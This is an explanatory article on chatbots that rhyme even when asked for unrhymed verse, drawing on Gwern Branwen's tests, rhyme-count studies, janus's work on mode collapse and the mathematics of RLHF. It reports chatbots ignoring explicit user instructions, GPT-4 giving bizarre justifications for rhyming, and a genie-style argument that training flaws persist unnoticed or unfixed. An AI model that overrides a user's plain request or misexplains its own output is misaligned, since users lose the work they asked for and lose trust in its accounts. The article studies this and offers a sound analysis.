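# Compulsive rhyming in tuned chatbots and its explanation as mode collapse

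## What Gwern Branwen observed

Compulsive rhyming is the tendency of some chatbots to write rhymed verse when the user has asked for verse without rhyme. Gwern Branwen, a writer on machine learning who had been testing language models on poetry since at least 2020, reported it from December 2022 onward in ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched on 30 November. When given the prompt "write a non-rhyming poem", ChatGPT produced rhymed four-line stanzas. Older and much weaker language models produced unrhymed verse easily. Branwen blamed the training on human ratings that had helped turn a language model into ChatGPT, and later cited the case in arguments about whether AI systems do what their makers intend.

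### Some terms

A language model is trained on a very large collection of documents to predict the next piece of text. A model with only this training is called a base model, and it only continues documents. If a line announces a poem, the model will probably produce one, perhaps followed by a remark about the poem or part of an unrelated web page.

To make an assistant, developers train the base model further so that it follows instructions and pleases users. The result is called a tuned model, whatever the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate chosen example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer, and train the language model to write answers that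 score highly with the reward model. Any quirk in the raters' taste can pass through the reward model into the assistant.

Most language models receive text as a series of numbers, each standing for a token, a frequent chunk of letters produced by byte-pair encoding. The number for "bliss" does not show that the word ends like "abyss", so the model has to learn rhymes indirectly, for instance from the many poems that put the two words at the ends of lines. Fluent rhyming therefore startled specialists. On 9 December, the computer scientist Tom Goldstein, posting as tomgoldsteincs (2022), shared ChatGPT conversations and asked whether such things should be possible at all, given the tokenizer.

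Free verse has no regular metre or regular rhyme, while blank verse has metre but no rhyme. Both satisfy a request for a non-rhyming poem, and neither is rare. Branwen guessed that ChatGPT's training data included hundreds of thousands of unrhymed poems, if not millions.

### From surprise to a weekly test

Branwen was at first puzzled that the rhymes were so good. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had rhymed badly, and Branwen had blamed byte-pair encoding for this kind of weakness since July of that year. Two days before ChatGPT's launch, people trying out a new tuned model, text-davinci-003, found that it could rhyme. Branwen considered possible reasons in tweets on 28 November 2022, archived in Gwern (2023). Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, seemed to think that the tokenization had not changed, and did not know why the tuning helped. Branwen wrote that OpenAI had perhaps added rhyming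 dictionaries or phonetic spellings to the training text. Branwen also proposed checking arithmetic and the shuffling of letters, which should have improved even more than rhyme if OpenAI had fixed the tokenization, since they take less learning than the sounds of English. ChatGPT rhymed even better, producing long runs of flawless couplets and quatrains that avoided the overused rhymes of pop songs. Leike denied that OpenAI had done anything special for rhyme.

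By 16 December Branwen had stopped believing in the new ability. In tweets from that day, kept in a second part of the archive, Gwern (2023), Branwen listed what ChatGPT got wrong outside its usual style. It paired words that look alike but sound different, failed to rhyme things the user had specified, could not get away from short-lined quatrains and couplets, and rhymed "even when told explicitly not to". Branwen concluded that ChatGPT had memorised more pairs of rhyming words without learning the sounds behind them, and that the tuning had "mode collapsed" it onto the one kind of verse it could do safely. (In mode collapse, a model's outputs concentrate on a few kinds of answer when many others would be valid.) A day earlier, for comparison, Branwen had asked the base model davinci to complete a poem by William Empson, and had liked the result enough to post it, remarking that you can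 get great stuff without rhyme.

In a longer comment that followed, Branwen described ChatGPT's poems as another case of the phenomenon in Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous researcher janus published three weeks before ChatGPT's release. Branwen wrote that a reader who has seen a few of the poems can recognise the next one almost instantly. They come in end-rhymed quatrains, with lines eerily regular in length and rhythm, and often close on something vaguely uplifting. Every other kind of poem was missing, and ChatGPT could rarely be made to write one with explicit instructions, examples, or the opening of a poem in another form to continue.

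In the same comment, Branwen describes testing whether ChatGPT understood rhyme. Given a home-made pun about something like crossing the road, ChatGPT produced six different explanations, all of them wrong. It did no better with novel rhymes. One reader objected that ChatGPT had found rhymes for some unusual words, with a few odd mistakes. Branwen answered that this reader had let the model choose its own response, so it could use pairs it had memorised. Branwen argued that the tester should instead pick both words and ask whether they rhyme, or ask about a pun that the model did not write. This is a fair point about method, though Branwen's own evidence here is a handful of conversations.

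When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Branwen at first thought it an improvement. Its default poems resembled ChatGPT's, and it "still seems to subtly keep falling into rhyming couplets", but a good prompt could get something different out of it. Branwen withdrew this judgment in a later note, writing that either OpenAI's updates had spoiled the poetry or the general jump in quality had made the first impression too favorable. In the undated summary *Generative AI mode collapse*, Branwen lists models' tendency to steer unrhymed text towards rhyme as a separate symptom from their refusal to write unrhymed poems.

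By the winter of 2023–24, Branwen had been giving ChatGPT the same request every week for about a year, and it had kept producing rhymed quatrains or ballads. When Branwen complained, it rhymed again, even when it had correctly named the rhyming words. Only the newest update had begun to produce an occasional valid poem. Google's Bard, which had just moved to the Gemini model, perhaps managed the task reliably. Later in 2024, Branwen roughly estimated that ChatGPT had gone from never being right to being right "closer to half the time" over the year. Progress was uneven, and ChatGPT sometimes seemed to get worse before the next update improved it. Branwen thought a real sample required about ten attempts.

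### The pizza poems

The best-documented single case comes from the same winter, but the model names are easy to confuse. OpenAI's base model of 2020 was davinci. Its models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, both from 2022, are tuned. The model named davinci-002, without the "text-" prefix, is a later base model that OpenAI offered as a replacement for the old GPT-3 and described as "not trained with instruction following". In a long comment on rhyming, Branwen wrote "davinci-002" and "davinci-003", evidently meaning the two tuned models, and a reader had to ask which ones Branwen had in mind. In the pizza comparison, however, davinci-002 is the base model.

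Branwen gave it one line to continue: "Below is a non-rhyming poem in free verse." At default settings, the first result was a title, "PIZZA", and six unrhymed, barely coherent lines about tomatoes, oil and cheeses, followed by text about five facilitators from around the world. Branwen then pasted the same opening, including the title, into ChatGPT running GPT-4, which returned five quatrains. "White" rhymes with "unite" in the second, "embrace" with "grace" in the third and "abyss" with "bliss" in the fourth. All four lines of the last quatrain rhyme, ending in "meal", "real", "appeal" and "zeal".

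Branwen commented that there were rhymes as far as the eye could see, which is a slight exaggeration. The first stanza has only "artistry" and "creativity", which match on a weak final syllable, and pairs such as "tenderness" and "presence" are loose at best. But the poem clearly rhymes, even though the prompt had explicitly ruled rhyme out.

The comparison supports only limited conclusions. Each model wrote just one poem. Branwen gave both the same prompt to keep them comparable, but it suits a base model, which continues documents, better than a chat model, which is tuned to respond to requests. Branwen said that the direct request had already failed hundreds of times. A model with little control over its line endings will fail to rhyme even without being told not to, so davinci-002's six lines of near-nonsense are good evidence that it does not drift into rhyme but rather poor evidence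 that it can follow the instruction. Davinci-002 is also not the model from which OpenAI made the chat version of GPT-4. The two differ in size and data as well as in tuning, and Branwen could only hope that davinci-002 resembled the older base models. Comparing GPT-4's own base model with its chat version would be cleaner. Branwen's essay *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?* (2023) treats those two as very different writers.

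Even with these discounts, the pizza poems make it hard to believe that leaving out rhymes takes more ability than GPT-4 had.

### Other people who saw it

The blogger Michael Leddy made a similar observation in February 2023. In *ChatGPT's twenty-line poems*, he complained that ChatGPT used the same form for nearly every poet, quatrains in iambic tetrameter, with clumsy rhymes and uplifting sentiments. His tags for the post include John Ashbery, Gertrude Stein and William Carlos Williams, who wrote little poetry of this kind.

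The poet Walt Hunter, who chaired the English department at Case Western Reserve University, appears in Vice's *ChatGPT Is Pretty Bad At Poetry, According To Poets*, from around the spring of 2023. Vice's reporter asked Hunter what had inspired one of his poems and typed the answer into ChatGPT. The reporter asked for a poem that didn't rhyme, but ChatGPT's poem rhymed anyway and kept returning to the words "childhood" and "loss". Hunter called the rhymes clunky and said a good poem does not bring in moss just because it rhymes with "loss".

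Jeffrey Ladish, posting on Twitter as JeffLadish (2023), reported the same problem on 16 March 2023, within days of GPT-4's release. Telling the chat version not to rhyme had no lasting effect, and when asked to show its work, it gave bizarre justifications. Ladish got around this by first asking for a list of words that do not rhyme, then asking for a poem that ended each line with a word from the list. This worked with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5, the older model behind ChatGPT. Someone replied that asking for "free verse" also seemed to work, which fits badly with the pizza poem, whose prompt had used those words. Others in the thread guessed at causes, including byte-pair encoding, heavy-handed RLHF and training text in which most poems rhyme.

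These are anecdotes, but they come from people who used different prompts for different purposes and who agree with Branwen on the main point. Ladish's workaround also showed that a model that rhymed when told not to could still write the unrhymed poem if the user chose the line endings.

### A failure of training or of intelligence?

Branwen brought up the weekly test in an argument about genies. In AI safety, the genie is an old metaphor for a powerful system that carries out a wish in a way the wisher never meant. A commenter had suggested that language models trained to follow instructions had largely resolved this worry, since they try to give people what they ask for. Branwen's counterexample was the non-rhyming poem. Nobody at OpenAI had intended to make such poems nearly impossible to get, and Branwen did not believe that any rater had lied about whether a poem rhymed. Branwen had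 reported hundreds of failures to the company, and no one had defended the behaviour as good, yet it persisted. Branwen asked what "the non-rhyming poem of human morality and values" is. If errors in training can go unnoticed, or be noticed and not fixed, on something as easy to check as rhyme, training may also go wrong on things that nobody knows how to check.

Branwen later wavered on the premise that nobody wanted the rhymes. In the spring of 2024, people argued publicly about ChatGPT's frequent use of words such as "delve", which some traced to the English of its raters. Branwen then thought it possible that raters had marked down all unrhymed poetry, since a rater without much feeling for English verse can recognise a rhyme more easily than a good poem without one. If so, some raters did prefer the rhymes when comparing poems, and the fault lies in how those preferences came to override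 a user's plain request.

Another commenter disputed that the case had anything to do with wishes. ChatGPT also failed at a puzzle that asks for a sequence of exactly twenty words with certain repetitions, satisfying most of the conditions but missing one. The commenter attributed both failures to the same bug, in which the model was clever enough to check an answer but not quite capable of producing it. Branwen replied that the puzzle was a different problem, one of counting and syntax, whereas trouble with unrhymed verse was specific to models with RLHF and had never affected GPT-3. The commenter answered that tuning changes a model's weights, so the model might have lost the ones it needed, and that a model that cannot consistently do a task is not capable of it. The commenter suggested having several different models check one another's poems.

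Branwen thought this circular. If "unintelligent" just means "does not do the task", then GPT-4 is less intelligent than GPT-3, which is not a useful conclusion. Branwen considered tuning superficial because it changes little in the model, and a suitable prompt or a small amount of further training can undo it. On this view, tuning had hidden the ability without destroying it. Branwen compared this to peekaboo, in which the mother's face is still there behind her hands.

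The evidence favours Branwen, at least for GPT-4, because the ability came back when the user supplied a list of line endings and so had never been lost. The commenter still has a point about GPT-3.5, where Ladish's trick failed and capability may have mattered more. Branwen's claim that ChatGPT knew what rhyme was is also in some tension with the earlier finding that it had never learned the sounds of words. Both can be true if memorised pairs are enough to avoid rhyme. They should be, since a model can keep "bliss" away from "abyss" just from having processed the two words together.

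A reader added a small experiment on 21 February 2024. In a fresh conversation, the reader asked GPT-4 whether a rhyming poem would be a good response to a request for a non-rhyming one. It answered no, and then wrote an unrhymed poem. Without that opening question it failed, even after the reader pointed out the failure. This looks like the kind of recovery that Branwen's view predicts, but Branwen was unimpressed because ChatGPT kept changing from one update to the next, and with so few attempts the reader might have been lucky.

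## How often chatbots rhyme, and what happens when they are told not to

Since these early reports, researchers have counted rhymes in thousands of poems, so most of the luck is gone from the results. They have measured different behaviors, though, because "compulsive rhyming" can mean three things. A chatbot may rhyme by default, when the user asks for a poem without specifying its form. It may rhyme after being told not to, as in Branwen's weekly test. Or it may reuse the same few rhymes, whether or not the user wanted any. Each can occur without the others. A chatbot that rhymes by default but stops on request is only following convention, and one that always stops on request may still pair "grace" with "embrace" whenever it does rhyme.

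### How software finds a rhyme

Most counts rely on pronouncing dictionaries, especially one from Carnegie Mellon University, which lists English words with their sounds. A program looks up the last word of each line and checks whether two words match from the last stressed vowel onward. A strict program counts "bliss" and "abyss" as a rhyme but misses "lens" and "begins", which GPT-4 rhymed in one poem. It also misses rhymes on words that the dictionary lacks, and it counts accidental matches. The researcher must decide how many matches make a rhymed poem, and that choice can change the results a great deal.

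Asking a chatbot to mark the rhymes would be simpler, but chatbots are bad at it. *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026) compares three language models with a dedicated program, RhymeTagger, on poems in seven languages. Claude did best of the three models in four of the languages, but no model came close to RhymeTagger in any of them. One error was marking a common rhyme scheme where the poem had a rarer one. In a ballad where only every other line rhymed, a model marked couplets, and so listed "freak" and "poem" as a rhyming pair. The bizarre justifications Ladish got from GPT-4 may have a similar origin.

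### When the user just asks for a poem

Walsh, Preus and Gronski, of the University of Washington, made the first large count in *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024). They collected 5,760 poems, half from GPT-3.5 and half from GPT-4, by giving each model every combination of 24 styles, 40 subjects and three wordings of the request. They compared these with 3,874 human examples from the websites of the Poetry Foundation and the Academy of American Poets, counting a poem once for each form it was listed under.

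About 90% of each model's poems had at least one end rhyme, compared with 65% of the human ones. On average, 64% of the lines in a GPT-3.5 poem and 65% in a GPT-4 poem rhymed, but only 29% in a human poem. Quatrains made up 67% of GPT-3.5's stanzas, 60% of GPT-4's and 17% of the human poets'. Among the 426 poems that the researchers annotated by hand, over 80% of the chatbot poems and around half of the human ones had patterns of end rhyme.

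These figures do not strictly measure how often chatbots rhyme by default, because only one of the 24 styles was plain "a poem". The others named a form, and some forms, such as the limerick, require rhyme. The mix of forms also differs between the two collections. Sonnets make up 22% of the human poems and prose poems 12%, while each makes up about 4% of the chatbot poems.

Forms in which rhyme is optional, such as the aubade (a poem about dawn) and the pastoral (a poem about country life), give stronger evidence. Every aubade and pastoral from the two models contained at least one end rhyme. Walsh and colleagues also print GPT-4's answer to a request for a limerick on social commentaries. A limerick has five lines rhyming AABBA, but GPT-4 wrote five quatrains in rhyming couplets, using its usual stanza even though the user had asked for a different rhyming form.

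*Cultural Collapse* (2025), a later study by Ryan Heuser, a digital humanities scholar at Cambridge, comes closer to measuring how often chatbots rhyme by default. It analysed 15,018 poems from nine models: two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude, and one each of DeepSeek, Gemini, Llama and OLMo. Of the 22 prompts, eight asked for rhyme, eight asked for unrhymed verse and six left the choice open ("Write a poem", "Write a short poem"). On the open prompts, the models rhymed between 93% and 99% of the time, with a mean of 95%. Two of these prompts asked for four-line stanzas or groups of two lines, which may suggest rhyme. But even if those two had produced only rhymed poems, the lowest-scoring model would still have rhymed about 90% of the time on the other four, assuming equal numbers of poems per prompt.

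Heuser's human baseline looks very different from Walsh and colleagues'. Among poets born since 1600, the share of rhymed poems stayed between 84% and 91% for three centuries, then dropped to 70% in the late nineteenth century, 14% in the early twentieth, and 4% among postwar poets. The gap between 4% and 65% has two causes.

One difference is the threshold for counting a poem as rhymed. Walsh and colleagues counted any poem with at least one rhyme, which a long poem can easily contain by chance. Heuser required at least four in ten lines to rhyme, because that cutoff best separated poems that the editors of a large poetry database had labelled as rhymed from those they had labelled as unrhymed. With this cutoff, 88% of the poems that the software classified as rhymed were correctly classified, and the software identified 90% of the rhymed poems.

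How unusual a chatbot's rhyming seems also depends on the poems it is compared with. The collection of Walsh and colleagues spans hundreds of years and includes 856 sonnets, while the 4% figure describes only postwar poets. A chatbot that rhymes 95% of the time is only slightly extreme compared with eighteenth-century poets but very strange compared with living ones.

Published poets may be the wrong comparison. *Do LLMs normalise or idealise?* (Rettberg, 2026), a set of notes from a reading group on a companion article by Heuser, reports an objection from Marianne Gunderson, a scholar of fan fiction. The web holds many amateur poems, and these may rhyme much more than literary ones do. Nobody in the discussion had a figure for how often amateur verse rhymes. If Gunderson is right, the chatbots' default is less odd than the 4% suggests, and closer to what many people mean by a poem. It would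 still be wrong for a chatbot to rhyme after the user has asked for something else.

### When the user asks for no rhyme

Walt Whitman wrote mostly in long, unrhymed lines, so asking for poems in his style is a convenient test of whether a chatbot can avoid rhyme, although he did rhyme occasionally, as in "O Captain! My Captain!". Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2023), in *Bits of Grass*, asked text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 300 poems each in Whitman's style, with a summary of what each poem should be about. Most came out in rhymed four-line stanzas. The researchers then gave GPT-4 as many examples as its prompt could hold, 17 Whitman poems with their summaries, and asked for 300 more. Only about a quarter of these were not in the rhymed style. When the researchers pointed out the rhymed quatrains in conversation and said they did not want them, the next poem usually had them again.

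GPT-4's training data certainly included Whitman, since it reproduced five of his poems almost word for word when asked to recite ten. The subjects may have made the task harder, because the summaries described poems by William Ernest Henley and Christina Rossetti, and Sawicki and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 did better on themes Whitman himself had used. They called the 17-example test preliminary, and they estimated the figure of a quarter by looking through the poems. Even so, 17 unrhymed examples are a far stronger hint than most users would give. An older GPT-3 model that the same group had trained further on Whitman's poems wrote much more like him. A classifier separated GPT-4's imitations from real Whitman almost perfectly, but it was only 61.5% accurate on the GPT-3 model's imitations, compared with 50% for guessing.

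A request for Whitman's style only implies that the poem should not rhyme, but most of Heuser's eight prompts for unrhymed verse were explicit, such as "Write a poem that does NOT rhyme". The models still rhymed 53% of the time on average, with large differences between them.

| Model | Rhymed when the prompt called for unrhymed verse | Excess rhyme when completing postwar poems (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
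| Gemini Pro | 88% | no figure given |
| OLMo2 | 83% | 0.84 |
| Claude (three models) | 50% | 1.46 |
| ChatGPT (two models) | 36% | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | 31% | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 | 25% | 0.98 |

False positives from the software explain little of this, since it found rhyme in only 4% of postwar human poems. The prompts are a bigger problem, because one asked for blank verse and another for a poem in the style of Whitman, and a model could fail either one by misunderstanding the form. Heuser reports that every model except ChatGPT tended to rhyme its blank verse, while ChatGPT had more trouble with the Whitman prompt.

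If each of the eight prompts produced the same number of poems, these two can add at most 25 percentage points to a model's score. Llama's 25% could therefore come entirely from misunderstood forms. To reach 88%, Gemini Pro would still have had to rhyme in at least 84% of the poems from the other six prompts, five of which explicitly ruled out rhyme and one of which asked for free verse. Claude would have had to rhyme in at least a third of them.

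Heuser's second test avoids the word "rhyme", since mentioning it, even to forbid it, might itself lead the models to rhyme. Heuser gave the models the first five lines of a published poem and its total length, and told them to complete it from memory if they could and otherwise to imitate its style and theme. After discarding completions that resembled the original too closely, Heuser had 8,571 completions of 5,823 poems. The models rhymed more after older openings than after modern ones, but when they continued postwar poems, all of them rhymed significantly more than the poets had.

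The last column of the table gives that excess as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data. By convention, a value above 0.8 is large. The models rank differently on the two tests. Llama rhymed least when the prompt called for unrhymed verse, but it had the second-largest excess when it had to infer the form from five lines. Following instructions and picking up a style from examples seem to be partly separate skills, and a chatbot weak in either can fall back into rhyme.

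### The same few rhymes

Branwen suspected in 2022 that ChatGPT was drawing on a stock of memorised rhyme pairs. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) shows how big such a stock can be. It uses the largest collection of chatbot poems so far, 1.13 million from 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Matthews and Hamilton combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects and had 19 models write the requests, so that the results would not depend on one person's wording. Each of the 16 models answered all 70,680 requests.

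The strictest count included only rhyming words at most two lines apart, to leave out accidental rhymes. Even by this count, every model rhymed thousands of different words, from 3,794 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 6,929 for the larger OLMo. The number of distinct rhyming pairs ranged from 9,817 to 20,077. Larger models tended to use more distinct words and pairs. But the most common 1% of pairs made up 31% to 50% of all occurrences, depending on the model, compared with about 12% in a sample of 1,442 human poems.

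Matthews and Hamilton warn that the human sample is small, has a different balance of forms and subjects, and comes from unusually good poets. In a small sample, most rhyme pairs appear only once or twice, so the top 1% cannot make up a large share. Each model wrote about 49 times as many poems, so its most common pairs could make up a much larger share. Drawing 1,442 poems from each model would make the comparison fairer and probably narrow the gap, but is unlikely to eliminate it, since the repetition is easy to see in smaller collections too. Walsh and colleagues found at least one of the words "embrace", "grace", "dance" and "dreams" in 87% of GPT-3.5's poems.

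The count of twenty thousand pairs rules out the explanation that chatbots repeat a few rhymes because they have no others. It does not show whether a model has learned the sounds of words. The models chose their own line endings, so, by Branwen's earlier argument, memorised pairs could produce the same count. It also does not show how often the models rhyme, because Matthews and Hamilton counted pairs and words but not the share of poems that rhymed.

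### The chatbots of 2026

Nobody appears to have published comparable rates for the leading chatbots of 2026. The 95% and 53% figures above come from the ChatGPT models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old, so they may not hold for current chatbots.

*POEMetric* (Li, Wang and Wilkinson, 2026), the closest recent study, tested 30 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Every prompt named a fixed form and its rhyme scheme, so the results do not show how often chatbots rhyme by default. When the prompt specified a ballad rhyming ABCB, some of the weaker models made the familiar error of also rhyming the first and third lines, producing ABAB.

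The other evidence is anecdotal and suggests a change. In The Nation (2026), the poet and columnist Katha Pollitt describes asking ChatGPT twice, about a year apart, for a poem in her own style. The first poem had the singsong rhyme and metre of a greeting-card jingle. In May 2026 ChatGPT wrote wistful free verse about a long meeting. In *Human Perception at a Red Light* (2026), Branwen had GPT-5.4 Pro rewrite a published poem, and it returned an unrhymed piece alternating between a machine's messages and a driver's thoughts, along with an alliterative poem and a sonnet. Branwen used an elaborate prompt, with ten drafts, ratings and rounds of criticism, so the example shows what the model can do with that much prompting but is little evidence of how it would answer a plain request. Heuser published all 22 prompts, so it would be easy to repeat the count on a current chatbot.

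## What mode collapse means and how tuning produces it

Branwen's term for what happened to ChatGPT's poems, mode collapse, comes from image generation. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Training rewards the first network when the second mistakes its images for real, which it can achieve by producing only a few kinds of convincing image. A GAN trained on handwritten digits, for instance, may draw only ones and sevens. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, here a kind of image common in the training data, and the network has collapsed onto a few of them. In November 2022 janus, writing for the AI safety company Conjecture, borrowed the term for "drastic biases toward particular completions and patterns" in tuned language models.

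Mode collapse is a matter of degree, so claiming it requires a baseline. janus compared tuned models with base models, while Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare a model with the people it is meant to imitate. They divide the chance that two independent model answers to the same prompt match by the chance that two human answers match. A ratio above 1 means mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means the model's answers are more varied than people's.

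A high rhyme rate is weak evidence of mode collapse by itself, because human poets can be just as uniform in not rhyming. Heuser found that 95% of chatbot poems rhyme when the request is open, so two of them will either both rhyme or both not rhyme about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Heuser's postwar poets rhymed only 4% of the time, so two of their poems will match about 92% of the time. The quatrains, even line lengths and uplifting endings that come with the rhymes are stronger evidence, as is the contrast with base models.

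### Twenty-five jokes

The closest parallel to the rhymes comes from the same chatbot in the same months. Between January and March 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT. They worded the request ten different ways and opened a new conversation each time so that one joke could not influence the next. Of the 1,008 jokes, 917 were versions of the same 25, and the top four made up about half of the total. One joke, about a scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field, appeared 140 times. All but one of the jokes were in question-and-answer form.

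All 25 were old jokes that anyone could find on the web. When Jentzsch and Kersting named a subject, ChatGPT wrote newer ones in the same form. In one, a neural network went to therapy because it was suffering from overfitting (learning its training examples too closely). Sometimes the result had only the form of a joke. Asked for a joke about cats, ChatGPT wrote that the cat had put his paw in the air to catch a snowflake.

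Jentzsch and Kersting's count establishes that ChatGPT's usual jokes were extremely narrow in range, which looks very much like a chatbot's tendency to write a poem about pizza in five rhymed quatrains. They did not ask ChatGPT for jokes in some other form, so their count leaves open whether a user could get it to tell a different kind. They also had no base model to compare it with, so they could not tell whether the tuning was to blame.

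### Defaults, temperature and model collapse

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) makes a distinction similar to the one between rhyming by default and rhyming against instructions. In "default collapse", a model's answers to neutral requests concentrate on one perspective. In "steerability loss", the model becomes worse at adopting another perspective when told to. Branwen complained about the second problem, which is more than a strong default.

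Mode collapse also differs from a low temperature. Temperature changes how a program samples from the model's probabilities without changing the model. Lowering it increases the most likely token's lead over the others, and the user can always reduce that lead by raising it again. If tuning only did this, a higher temperature would restore the lost variety.

Model collapse is a different problem with a similar name. When developers train several generations of models on text written by earlier models, the rarer kinds of text disappear. Skobelev and colleagues mention this process alongside their own subject. Mode collapse can happen in a single round of tuning, without any AI-written text.

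### What janus saw in text-davinci-002

Janus's observations in a post for Conjecture are mostly about text-davinci-002, the tuned model that OpenAI offered before ChatGPT. When janus asked it "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered, it replied nearly the same way every time, saying that there was no one answer to this question. It gave almost the same reply to "Are AIs real?" It often assigned the next token a probability above 99%. The base model davinci gave much more varied responses.

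janus first suspected that the tuning data had taught the model a tactful answer to controversial questions, and that it was treating bugs as one. A piece of fiction made this less convincing. janus had the model continue a story, in the clipped style of the forum 4chan, about a lawyer hired to represent Google's chatbot LaMDA. In version after version, the narrator simply left. The tuning data can hardly have contained many stories like that, so the narrowness seemed to have spread well beyond the examples that taught it.

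Mode collapse was plainest with random numbers. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. With other wordings, the most likely number changed, often to 33 or 42, and it usually got between 10% and 70% of the probability. When the prompt described a fair die, the model favoured the highest number. But when janus made the prompt look like a Python programming session, text-davinci-002 produced a fairly even spread, better than davinci's. Ladish's list of line endings was likewise an unusual prompt that recovered something the ordinary request could not.

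janus then tried raising the temperature. At 1.4 the answers about bugs barely changed. At 1.9 they broke down into nonsense, but until the first stray word derailed them they were still heading for "no one answer". The leading token was so far ahead that any setting high enough to give the sensible alternatives a chance let in the senseless ones too.

In the last test, janus edited an answer partway through and let the model continue at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely token. One edit inserted the idea that some people believe in bugs "because they naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The model continued in that vein for a while, then ended with exactly the same sentence as before, which left the reality of bugs up to the individual. After several edits, one finally led the model to conclude that bugs are probably real. janus called such recurring endings attractors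 and found none in the base model. This was a small test on one question, but the result resembles what happened when Branwen gave ChatGPT the opening of a poem in another form and still got rhymed quatrains.

janus also passed on a story from Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI. Christiano's team had accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the text ended in a wedding party. Usually the story found a plausible way there. At least once, the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story that had a wedding party in it. The team used only fiction prompts, and janus was retelling the story from memory, but nothing else in the post connects an attractor so directly to a reward.

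### The correction and the dispute over RLHF

janus's title originally ended with the words "due to RLHF". By 19 November 2022 janus had learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. It had used supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that raters had given seven out of seven. janus had discussed the model's oddities with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had corrected the mistake. The observations still stood, but they no longer counted against RLHF in particular.

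RLHF may still have contributed indirectly to mode collapse in text-davinci-002. According to Leike, the top-rated outputs used to train it came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models, if any. If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have copied their habits.

In March 2023 a second post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and found that the newer model did not strongly favor 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's probabilities were not consistently more spread out than those of the tuned models. A base model even produced the lawyer's departure in six of ten continuations. The post suggested that RLHF might cause less mode collapse than ordinary fine-tuning because it includes a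 penalty for moving away from the starting model, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks.

The comparison has weaknesses. Two of the four number prompts imitated a computer session, a format in which janus had already found text-davinci-002's numbers fairly even. The lawyer stories were sampled at temperature 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive. The post also acknowledged that, in OpenAI's newly published report on GPT-4, RLHF had made the model's probabilities less reliable and more concentrated.

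Branwen replied in a comment under the March post that it was hard "to not believe my lying eyes". After a few hours of trying to get Japanese waka verse from text-davinci-003, Branwen did not have one usable poem. The poems all read like greeting cards, "although at least they didn't rhyme". Text-davinci-002 easily varied its subjects and even changed form. Branwen ranked davinci first for variety, text-davinci-002 second and text-davinci-003 last, and thought janus might be right about the phenomenon but unlucky in the examples.

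Branwen also objected to the post's use of entropy, a number that is high when a model spreads its probability over many next tokens. A story can have many possible next words at every step and still end in a wedding party, just as a weak chess player can play many different games against a grandmaster and lose them all. Branwen suggested comparing the meanings of whole texts with embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The post's author had tried this and given up because the software gave similar answers very different lists. Neither side settled the matter, but Branwen's objection was a good one, and later measurements support it.

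### How a small preference becomes a rule

The penalty in RLHF limits how far a model moves from its starting point, but it does not stop a small preference from growing into a near-certainty. In the usual form of RLHF, training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the model has moved by averaging log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers.

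At the best possible solution, reward − β × log(new probability / old probability) has to be the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, the model could gain by shifting some probability to the first. Solving for the new probability gives

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities must still add up to 1.

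Suppose that 4% of the starting model's poems rhyme, and that every rhymed poem earns 1 more unit of reward than every unrhymed one. The odds of rhyme start at 1 to 24, and training multiplies them by exp(1/β). With β = 0.5, the multiplier is about 7.4, and about 24% of the tuned model's poems rhyme. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, and 99.9% rhyme. Half the poems rhyme when β is about 0.31.

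In reward models, a reward difference of 1 usually means that about 73% of raters would choose the better answer, which is not an extreme preference. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. In its example, 80% of raters prefer one of two answers. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before tuning, then at β = 0.1 it ends up giving the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time.

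The formula describes where training would end if it worked perfectly, and real training stops earlier. The effective strength of a given β also depends on the size of the rewards. But GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that better training would not help, because the narrow result is the correct solution to the problem developers have set. They also show that when two answers earn equal reward, their relative odds stay as they were before training, whatever the value of β. So sharpening can turn a slight preference for rhyme into a rule only if the reward model favours rhyme, or something that tends to come with it.

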